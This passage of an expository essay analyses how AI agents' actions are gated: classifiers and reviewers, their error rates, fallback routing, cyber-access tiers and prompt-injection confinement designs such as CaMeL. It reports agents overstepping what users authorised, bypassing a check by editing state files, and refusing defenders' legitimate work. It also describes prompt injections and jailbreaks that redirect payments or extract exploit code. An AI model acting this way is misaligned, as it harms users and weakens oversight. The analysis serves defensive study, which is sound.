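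Authorisation is the only criterion that a router can't determine from the action or the data. Sharma and colleagues describe an agent asked by its user to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent. The correct call changes standing order 7 to the new amount, but an attacker has planted text in the notice to make the agent redirect standing order 6 to the attacker's account. Both calls use the same tool, and only the user's request shows which one is legitimate.

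OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a reviewer for the company's programming agent, Codex, that considers risk and authorisation separately. It can approve a low-risk action outright, and a high-risk one if the user has authorised it clearly enough. Separating the two makes sense for payments, which are risky even when someone is entitled to order them. But people seldom spell out what they are authorising. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested programming agents on harmless but vague instructions and found that they consistently acted on the wrong target or went further than the user intended.

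### How auto mode reaches a decision

Claude Code's auto mode uses all of these criteria except topic. By default it lets the agent read and write security-related code when the task calls for it, although the subject might sound alarming. Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order in which the software considers each action:

1. If one of the user's own rules allows the action, forbids it or requires a prompt, that rule normally settles the matter. Auto mode suspends allow rules broad enough to let almost any program run.
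2. Read-only actions and edits inside the working folder go ahead, apart from changes to certain protected files.
3. Almost everything else goes to the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to do the job.

After repeated blocks, the software asks a person, but no one is available during an unattended run. In March 2026, the software ended such a run once the run reached the limit on blocks. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent keep working.

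The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, with the agent's commentary removed. It checks the action against a list of things to block, then a list of exceptions, then what the user asked for. It has two stages. The first is quick and answers only yes or no, while the second rereads the same material and writes out its reasoning before deciding. Most actions don't reach the second stage, which reduces computation.

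Many of the blocking rules depend on whether an action can be undone and how far its effects reach. The agent may delete a job it started earlier in the session, but not a shared resource it didn't create. It may send code to the repository it is working in, unless the code contains secrets, or the repository is public and the code doesn't belong there. The same command can therefore be allowed or blocked depending on where the data ends up.

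The rules on consent are stricter than most people would expect from a colleague. A user who says "you can force-push" (overwrite a software project's shared history) has not authorised the action, because the message doesn't name the branch. An approval normally covers one action, while a prohibition lasts until the user lifts it. However, the classifier has to find the prohibition in the conversation each time, so it can be lost when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a written deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee. Under rules like these, "sort out the Harcourt invoice" would not authorise the payment agent to change Harcourt's account number.

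### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for both stages together:

| Error | Items tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless real calls blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager real actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage receives only what the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover anything the first stage missed. The table implies that it cleared about 95% of the false alarms it received (1 − 0.4/8.5). It also cleared about 11% of the real overeager actions that the first stage had caught ((17 − 6.6)/(100 − 6.6)). Without the second stage, auto mode would stop the agent on about one harmless call in twelve.

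The 9% to 30% range around the 17% miss rate (calculated with the Wilson method for small samples) accounts only for chance. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or it was flagged later. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect. The default classifier has also moved to a newer model since March, so current error rates could be different.

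In one case Anthropic examined, the user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of changes to the code. The classifier detected that the agent was about to force-push but wrongly allowed it, treating the request as permission. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as permission to do something similar again. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. This is hard to solve with wording alone, since the user may not have thought about force-pushing at all.

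The invoice firm's five false alarms out of six came from assuming ten dangerous steps in 10,000, and a different number would change that share considerably. Let d be the share of actions that are dangerous, m the false-negative rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

d(1 − m) / (d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f)

With m at 17% and f at 0.4%, 10,000 actions would give these results:

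| Dangerous actions | Caught | Harmless actions blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

Of ten dangerous actions, the first stage alone would catch about nine, but it would also block about 850 harmless ones. Nobody would read that many false alarms carefully. Auto mode returns a blocked action to the agent, so after a false alarm the agent usually just tries again, without taking up anyone's time.

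OpenAI's reviewer for Codex works in a similar way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent needs no approval. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those cases and asked a person in the other three, and a person can consider three questions much more carefully than 720.

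The OpenAI reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions in tests, but those actions were synthetic, so the figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 83% on real ones. Trębacz and colleagues also report that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, misled the reviewer into approving commands. The researchers say the reviewer doesn't guarantee security and is never shown what an agent does inside the sandbox.

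### Dangerous actions that look routine

Auto mode has a similar gap, because edits to project files go ahead without review. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests that left the target, extent or risk of the work unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the actions that changed something were file edits, which bypassed the classifier. When a command-line tool was missing, for example, agents often got the same effect by editing the file that recorded the system's state.

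The gap explains only part of the result, because the classifier still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions among the 160 that reached it, and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests on purpose, so these rates don't contradict the 17% from everyday work at Anthropic. They suggest that the classifier is weakest when it is hardest to tell what the user has authorised. The invoice firm could create the same gap by keeping payee records in a folder that its agents may edit freely, because a change of account number would then count as routine.

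Sharma and colleagues tested whether defences would allow calls that a task didn't need. They used 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite that covers banking, travel and office work. Auto mode allowed about 54% of the unneeded calls that reached it, or 30% when weighted by harm. Four research defences allowed between 8% and 13% by the weighted measure. But auto mode refused at most 8 of 316 legitimate calls, while the research defences refused between 17 and 127.

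Auto mode looks for serious harm and was not meant to enforce least privilege, so it allows reads that are merely unnecessary. The test was also somewhat artificial, because Sharma and colleagues had to put each call into the agent's standing instructions to get the agent to attempt it. When they put the instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every call. This is roughly what one would expect if the classifier treats the user's word as authorisation, and it means that anyone who can write in the user's name can do much of what the user can.

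### How well people judge the same actions

In Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, the testers knew they were being evaluated but not why, and no dangerous command ran even if they approved it. They refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, while auto mode blocked 937.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. If a person had checked every command after the classifier, the total caught would have risen from 937 to 943. The testers stopped only 5% of what the classifier missed, so on this evidence a tired human reviewer is a poor backup for a classifier.

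The experiment measured only how many dangerous commands each reviewer caught, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The danger was also plain from the command itself, which is the easiest case for a classifier that reads commands.

People scored better in Yan's experiment. It had 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, and each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action stopped about 60% of those seven and approved the rest. They had fewer decisions to make than a programmer does, the prompts were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions went beyond the user's request. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Of 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few users would mind,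 but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Another group in the same study wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when asked later, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. An "ask" rule gives little protection if people usually approve the request. The groups were not perfectly comparable, because Yan recruited some of the rule-writers after the random assignment had ended.

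Approval prompts can leave out what a user needs to judge the risk. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt may show a short command that runs a script without showing what the script does. Reviewing the finished code later doesn't always help, because an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the code, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out.

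People seem to review plans more carefully than individual permission prompts. Claude Code users approve 97% of those prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are presumably about quality rather than safety. Even so, the invoice firm would probably get a more careful review from its accountant by asking for approval of one payment run, with the payees and amounts listed, than by asking about each command that carries it out.

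Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

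Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found further weaknesses in the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were deliberately difficult, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

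### Judging a command by its effects

Wu and colleagues go much further in giving the reviewer more facts. Their example is a command meant to clear old build files before recompiling a program. In one folder it deletes only those files, but in another, whose build script contains different instructions, it deletes the source code and its entire history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which it will do.

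The CAPER system runs an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's sandbox, which has no network connection, then runs the command and holds back the output. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read, and whether the command tried to contact anything outside the sandbox. A separate model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason.

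Wu and colleagues tested it on SABER, a set of 682 programming tasks with a built-in opportunity for harm, and on 102 tasks of their own in which the damage was hidden inside a tool. Each of their own tasks had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on hidden-damage tasks | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
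| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The comparison isn't quite fair to auto mode, because Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent. But CAPER used the same two models. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with CAPER inside Claude Code and changed nothing else, harm on the hidden-damage tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Relying on the text of the command was the main limitation, at least on tasks designed to hide the danger from anyone reading it.

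In a further test, CAPER's reviewer worked without a report of effects, and it allowed harm in 17.6% of the hidden-damage tasks and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects by reading the files involved, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With observed effects, harm was 7.8% and the reviewer blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Predictions were enough to make the reviewer cautious, but it needed observed effects to recognize harmless commands. Adding the observed effects raised the cost only slightly, from 1.7 cents to about 1.9 cents a task.

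The timing of the judgment also matters. YoloFS, an earlier system, also shows each command's effects, but it shows them to the agent afterwards and relies on the agent to undo any damage. Harm remained in 35.3% of the hidden-damage tasks. In 36 of the 102 runs, the agent never reversed anything, and 33 of those ended in harm.

CAPER has gaps that a determined attacker could use. A program might detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful until it runs outside, or an attacker might spread a harmful change over several commands that each look innocent. Wu and colleagues tested neither. Their method also works only where the system can undo the effects. The invoice firm could try a change to a payee record on a copy and compare the old and new account numbers, but it couldn't test a payment this way, because restoring a snapshot doesn't bring money back from someone else's bank.

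## How the executor is chosen

Once a firm has estimated how likely a subtask is to cause harm and how much it could lose, it can compare that loss with the price of a safer executor. Suppose the ordinary executor would cause a loss L with probability p, while a safer one would cause it with a lower probability q but costs an extra c. The router should choose the safer executor when

(p − q) × L > c

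The left side is the loss that the safer executor prevents on average. The Yellow Book's risk index had no equivalent of c, because it set a minimum standard regardless of expense.

### What a phone call is worth

Suppose an email asks the invoice firm to change Harcourt's account number before it pays a $40,000 invoice. An agent could make the change at once, or the accountant could first phone Harcourt, which takes $20 worth of time. Assume that one such request in 200 is fraudulent, that every fraud fools the agent, and that the call exposes nine frauds in ten. Then p is 0.5% and q is 0.05%, so the call prevents an average loss of $180. It would break even if only one request in 1,800 were fraudulent. The same call would prevent an average loss of less than three cents on a $300 payment to an account already on record, where perhaps one payment in 10,000 goes wrong.

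The firm has to guess these probabilities, and guessing too low costs much more than guessing too high. If the firm guesses one fraud in 5,000 requests when the real figure is one in 200, the call's expected saving comes out at only $7.20, so the router skips it and leaves the firm $160 worse off per request on average. In the opposite case, the firm spends $20 to save $7.20, and overestimating the danger can never waste more than that $20.

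When a probability is uncertain, the router should therefore use the weighted average of the plausible values rather than the likeliest one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the fraud rate is one in 5,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 200. The average is about one in 1,500. At that rate the call saves about $24, so even a fairly weak suspicion of the higher rate justifies making the call.

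The rule works less well when the loss is catastrophic. Suppose the payment agent can reach an account holding $5 million, and losing that money would close the firm. If the chance of this is one in a million per task, the average loss is $5, so a firm following the rule would reject a $20 safeguard. But averages suit bets that the firm can repeat, and it couldn't repeat this one after going bankrupt. The firm also couldn't know that the chance was so small. Even if the agent made 10,000 test payments without a disaster, the usual statistical rule of thumb would put the chance below about three in 10,000 with 95% confidence, which still allows an average loss of up to $1,500 per task. A daily limit of $50,000 at the bank is a better answer, because it caps L and the firm can impose it without estimating p.

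### Handing a request to a weaker model

The loss from a biological weapon can't be capped the way a bank limit caps a financial loss, so a company whose model could help build one has to lower the chance of helping. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that sophisticated actors can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Honest research can also look alarming. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

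Anthropic usually passes a blocked question to a less capable model instead of leaving it unanswered. The company calls this a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for four kinds of content:

| Content | Examples | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Building exploits or malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
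| Biology and chemistry with both good and harmful uses | Virology, toxicology, drug design | Opus 5 answers |
| Development of frontier language models | Distributed training systems, AI chip design | An Opus model answers |
| Distillation, or copying the model's abilities | Extracting its private reasoning | No recommended fallback for developers, so the refusal stands |

The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a fallback without typing anything unusual. If a security consultant's invoice described malware the consultant had removed, the invoice firm's extraction agent might finish the job on a weaker model.

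Whether a question goes to a fallback model depends on the capabilities of the model that receives it as well as on the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5.5 passes risky biology questions to Opus 5, which has no biology fallback because it is less able to carry out long research projects.

Anthropic's apps notify the user when the model has switched and show which model answered. The conversation stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back, which may trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the request or manually send it to a weaker model.

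Developers who build on the models have to set up the fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says they can accept the company's recommended model for each category or name up to three of their own. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's servers send later turns of that conversation straight to the model that answered, so the developer doesn't pay for a refusal at every turn. The first fallback leaves a visible marker in the response, but later turns have none because no model refused them. The developer's orchestrator must therefore read the field that names the model, or it could credit Fable with work that Opus did.

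Switching to a fallback model reduces harm only to the extent that the fallback is less capable than the original. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case in which the difference in capability was close to zero. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic gave other models the same task, and every model it tested could write that demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

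Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique anyway. It works in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company argues that it deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of probably benign requests so that someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards usually reaches only the margin. This is plausible for narrow tricks, but the margin inconveniences honest users every day and helps only when someone attacks.

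Better classifiers can reduce the number of fallbacks. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable now handles most questions about symptoms and lab results, but professional work in virology or drug design still triggers a fallback. Anthropic says waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months.

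OpenAI has handled flagged requests in more than one way. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system in April that rerouted suspicious requests in OpenAI's programming agent to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, and showed a notice. A later OpenAI help page for GPT-5.6 describes a message that lets the user choose between waiting for extra safety checks, which may take time, and retrying on a faster model that may be less capable. For the API, the service developers use, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company may temporarily limit access after repeated signs of suspicious activity while it reviews the account.

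### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 originally had one safeguard that gave no notice. It applied to requests for help with building frontier language models, such as designing the systems that train them. According to the system card, Anthropic's description of the model's tests and safeguards, Fable would answer these requests itself rather than fall back to another model, but interventions would make the answer less effective without the user knowing. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the passage at length on his blog the day after the launch. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026).

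The company was worried that recent models could speed up their own development. Its terms already banned the use of Claude to build competing models, and it said that enforcing the ban through the safeguards would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms." That is a reason to limit the help, but a visible fallback would also limit it. The better argument for secrecy is that a notice shows evaders which wording the classifier caught, so they can keep rephrasing until the notice disappears. Someone who receives a poor answer with no explanation may not realise that a safeguard was applied.

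Secrecy harms everyone else. An engineer who gets a bad design can't tell whether the model is weak at the task or the safeguard has intervened, and may build on the design either way. A user who doesn't know about a false alarm can't report it, so the company loses evidence it needs to improve the classifier. Secrecy also affects people outside the 0.03%, since anyone working near the subject has to wonder whether the safeguard caused each disappointing answer. It creates a more basic problem for a system that routes by risk, because an executor's trust level rests on its past performance, and that record is a poor guide if a company can secretly make the executor worse on particular tasks.

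Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* considered the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and the hidden filter the damaging part of the story. Within days of the launch, Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals. The classifiers remain on Fable 5.1, and Opus 5.5 has similar ones. Anthropic now discourages probing partly by charging for some refused requests, so users at least know what happened.

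### Choosing by who is asking

A request to find vulnerabilities in code reads the same whether it comes from the code's owner or an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gave this ambiguity as the reason for a programme that began in February and loosens safeguards for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. By May, the programme had three levels of access, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026): the ordinary model, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and a specialised model for work such as authorised penetration testing.

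OpenAI reorganised the programme in August under the name Daybreak. Anthropic's equivalent had a single level until October and now has three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out. The two programmes currently divide the work like this:

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
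| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, vulnerability research |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |

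Anthropic's checks become stricter at each level. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team Access must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic, and must supply evidence that it does red-team work, such as professional accreditation or a redacted test report. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government review every applicant together. Much of the paperwork concerns account security, because anyone who takes over an approved account gets its privileges. OpenAI has required hardware security keys on individual Daybreak accounts since September.

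In OpenAI's programme, approval has no effect until an administrator enables the access for particular people or projects, and users of the Codex app must also switch it on themselves. This is a sensible use of least privilege, because a security analyst does not need loosened safeguards while writing ordinary software. OpenAI also ties the tiers to the strength of the model. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red, and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates at its highest level of cyber risk, requires a separate approval on top of Red.

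Loosening the outer safeguards may achieve very little if the model itself still refuses. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, which removes the classifiers around the model but doesn't change Sol's training to decline such requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained partly to refuse less, completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for the previous specialised model. Red is meant for this kind of work, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how useful Blue is for everyday defence.

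Some things remain off limits to everyone. In every tier, Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request that states a malicious purpose. OpenAI forbids work on systems that the user neither owns nor has permission to test, and approved customers may not share their access with outsiders. Under the cost rule, checking someone's identity lowers p but not L, so if L is large enough, even a very well-checked applicant should not get help.

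Identity checks also provide evidence about only one of the four dangers, a user with bad intent. When a verified analyst's agent opens a malware sample, it reads material written by a criminal, and the identity check does not stop it from obeying instructions in that material. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards bring risks from misaligned behaviour as well as misuse, and urges Daybreak customers to run them in isolated environments with automatic review of their actions.

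A rule based on identity also needs a reliable way to check identity. On June 12, 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later.

Even when the checks work, they give AI companies unusual power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that these companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. In an October version of its rules, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and that it considered whether someone could force an applicant to hand over access. It can also narrow or withdraw access later. Anthropic's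 concerns are reasonable, but a hospital's security team might find that how quickly it can analyse an attack depends on a supplier's judgment of its paperwork.

### Defenders refused help

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), by David Bianco of Cisco's security research group Talos, describes how a model's refusal hampered Hugging Face in July 2026. The company was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents when its usual cloud model refused to help with the forensic work. Investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run, and the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face could switch quickly because its business is hosting such models, but most companies under attack could not.

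Refusals extended beyond one emergency. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback is consistent with this. If security analysts accounted for 2% of sessions and all of their sessions fell back, 98% of sessions overall could still involve no fallback.

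OpenAI says its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work and offers Daybreak as the remedy. Anthropic says it knew its wide margin would frustrate people, and accepted this so that everyone else could use the model. It tells approved users to expect some wrongful blocks even after verification. Anthropic aims to review Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though Red Team reviews are currently taking longer. A firm therefore needs to apply before an intrusion if it wants access as soon as it discovers one.

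The cost rule helps explain why these complaints persist. The invoice firm's owner loses both the $20 for an unnecessary phone call and the $40,000 if nobody calls. With a model's safeguards, the company sets the margin that causes the defender to lose hours. The company also loses some business and goodwill, so it has a reason to narrow the margin, though probably a weaker one than the defender would have.

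Bianco argues that attackers don't face this penalty, because they can pick open-weight models that seldom refuse, and that these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning ability. To the extent this is true, blocking a request protects less than it used to, since p − q shrinks when the attacker can get similar help elsewhere. The argument is weakest for the most dangerous abilities, where restricted models still offer something that open-weight ones don't. Bianco also advises security teams to measure how often their models refuse them and to keep a substitute ready, which is sound advice whether or not the argument is right.

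### Adjusting trust as the work goes on

A verification tier stays the same until somebody reviews it, but the risk can change from one step to the next. Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, proposes continually adjusting how much authority the orchestrator hands over. This authority is measured by a number α, from 0, where the agent only makes a recommendation, to 1, where it acts alone. As risk rises, a small neural network gives more weight to safety and less to efficiency, which lowers α. A separate constraint requires the decision to be safe with probability at least 1 − δ. In a proposed hospital version, α could not exceed 0.7 for severely ill patients.

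For values between 0 and 1, the system blends the agent's action with a standard one. This could work for an investment portfolio, where the agent might control 70% of the money, but it makes no sense for an account number, which is either right or wrong. Sun's example setting of δ = 0.05 would allow 50 unsafe decisions in 1,000, far too many for payments.

Sun's paper proposes testing the scheme on hospital records, share prices and schoolwork, but reports no experiments. Its main theorem is that giving safety more weight never makes the resulting policy less safe, but one of the theorem's assumptions is nearly the same claim, so the proof adds little. The paper also divides responsibility along a chain of agents and states that the shares add up to 1, but under its own formula they add up to the first agent's α. If two agents have α values of 0.8 and 0.5, each gets a share of 0.4, and the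 remaining 0.2 presumably stays with the orchestrator.

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, base an agent's permissions on its record. They score each agent from 0 to 1 on five layers: whether its statements are reliable, whether it behaves cooperatively, whether it keeps to its role, how it deals with other agents, and whether it follows the institution's rules. Each check that the agent passes or fails updates a score. Older results gradually count for less, and a failure counts for more than a success. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks and each failure counts ω times as much as a success, its score settles at

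T = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ))

With ω = 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks ends up with a score of only 0.75. A low score on a basic layer also drags down the layers that depend on it, so an agent that gets its facts wrong can't make up for it by being agreeable. At each step, the system grants capability c, such as making a payment, only if

Φ ≥ θ_c, and T̃_ℓ ≥ θ_c,ℓ for every layer ℓ that c requires

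Here T̃_ℓ is the score for layer ℓ after those deductions, Φ is an overall score weighted heavily towards the weakest layer, and the θs are thresholds that the operator sets. The system recalculates the scores at every step and withdraws the permission as soon as either condition fails.

The test was a numerical simulation of a single agent, without a language model. For 80 steps the agent was reliable on every layer. Its factual reliability then fell to 30% while it remained cooperative, as if someone had taken it over and told it to stay polite. Over 400 runs, the system withdrew the high-risk permission after 3.1 steps on average. A system that measured only cooperative behaviour would never have withdrawn it.

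The speed is less impressive than it sounds, because the overall score was probably close to the threshold before anything went wrong. By the paper's update formula, three steps would lower the factual score only from about 0.75 to about 0.68. An honest agent with an unlucky run of checks might therefore lose its permission too, and the results don't include how often that happened. The simulation also assumes that a check on each layer gives useful evidence at every step, but building such checks is most of the difficulty with real agents.

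Even a well-kept record would help the invoice firm detect only slow deterioration. A thousand correct payments would give the payment agent a high score, but a prompt injection can compromise it in a single step. If the system needs three steps to notice, the agent may already have made three payments.

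## How an executor that reads untrusted material is confined

Since 2023, several researchers have designed systems on the assumption that any model that reads outside text may already be under an attacker's control. These systems are meant to stay safe even if nobody notices a prompt injection in time.

### Two models with a program between them

Simon Willison described a simple version in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). A privileged model takes the user's request, plans the steps and can use tools, but never receives text from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside text and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller connects them and stores emails, web pages and the quarantined model's answers in variables. It gives the privileged model the names of the variables but never their contents.

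Suppose a clerk at the invoice firm types "pay the invoice in Harcourt's latest email".

1. The privileged model asks for Harcourt's latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as EMAIL, and reports only that EMAIL now exists.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find the amount and the account number in EMAIL. The controller gives the quarantined model the text and stores the answers as AMOUNT and ACCOUNT.
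3. The privileged model orders a payment of AMOUNT to ACCOUNT. The controller fills in the real values and sends the payment.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to pay every supplier twice, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't pay anyone.

Willison makes one exception, which lets the quarantined model's answer go straight to the privileged model if ordinary software can confirm that it belongs to a fixed set, such as "invoice", "complaint" or "other". Free text still has to stay in a variable because it can carry a new instruction, which a word from that list can't.

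Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets raw text reach the privileged model defeats the whole design. It also gives the user little protection, because a hijacked quarantined model could write a summary that persuades them to paste confidential data into a criminal's website.

The pattern's more serious weakness is that a thief can steal the payment without changing the plan. If a hidden instruction in the email makes the quarantined model return the thief's account number, the privileged model still orders the payment the clerk requested, but the controller sends it to the thief. The privileged model can't detect the switch because it never receives the contents of ACCOUNT. A forged invoice works equally well without a hidden instruction, since the thief's number is then the correct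 number to extract.

### CaMeL and the history of a value

A 2025 paper from Google DeepMind by Debenedetti and colleagues, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, pointed out this weakness and proposed a system called CaMeL to deal with it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The clerk's request might become:

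```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Harcourt")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email)
pay(account=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

A custom interpreter then runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources, so the account number still counts as coming from an outside email even though the quarantined model produced it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against that tool's policy. The firm could let the agent fetch email at any time but pay only account numbers from the firm's own payee records. The program above would fail that check, and the interpreter could refuse the payment or ask a person.

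A better program would look up Harcourt's account in the payee records and take only the amount from the email. The policy would then have to cover the amount too, perhaps by capping it at what the firm owes according to the ledger. CaMeL's main drawback is that somebody has to write such policies for each tool and keep them up to date. Willison has two decades of experience in application security and still finds such rules hard to think through. Policies that send too many calls to a person for approval also bring back the problem of users who approve everything.

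CaMeL doesn't depend on a model that is good at recognising attacks, which Willison sees as a great advantage. The quarantined model can also be small and cheap, since finding a number in a document is easier than planning. If the firm ran that model on its own computers, the planning model's supplier would never see the firm's mail.

### FIDES and the choice to look

CaMeL's privileged model writes its program before any tool runs, so it can't handle a request such as "do whatever Harcourt's email asks", where the steps depend on text it isn't allowed to read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that works one step at a time, like an ordinary agent, and can handle some of these requests.

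FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label that lists who may read it. Anything based on several pieces of data is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all of them may read it. For example, if the clerk and the accountant may read a ledger entry, and the clerk and Harcourt may read an email, only the clerk may read a text based on both. The planner's context has a combined label of the same kind.

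Before a tool call goes ahead, FIDES checks it against rules of two main types:

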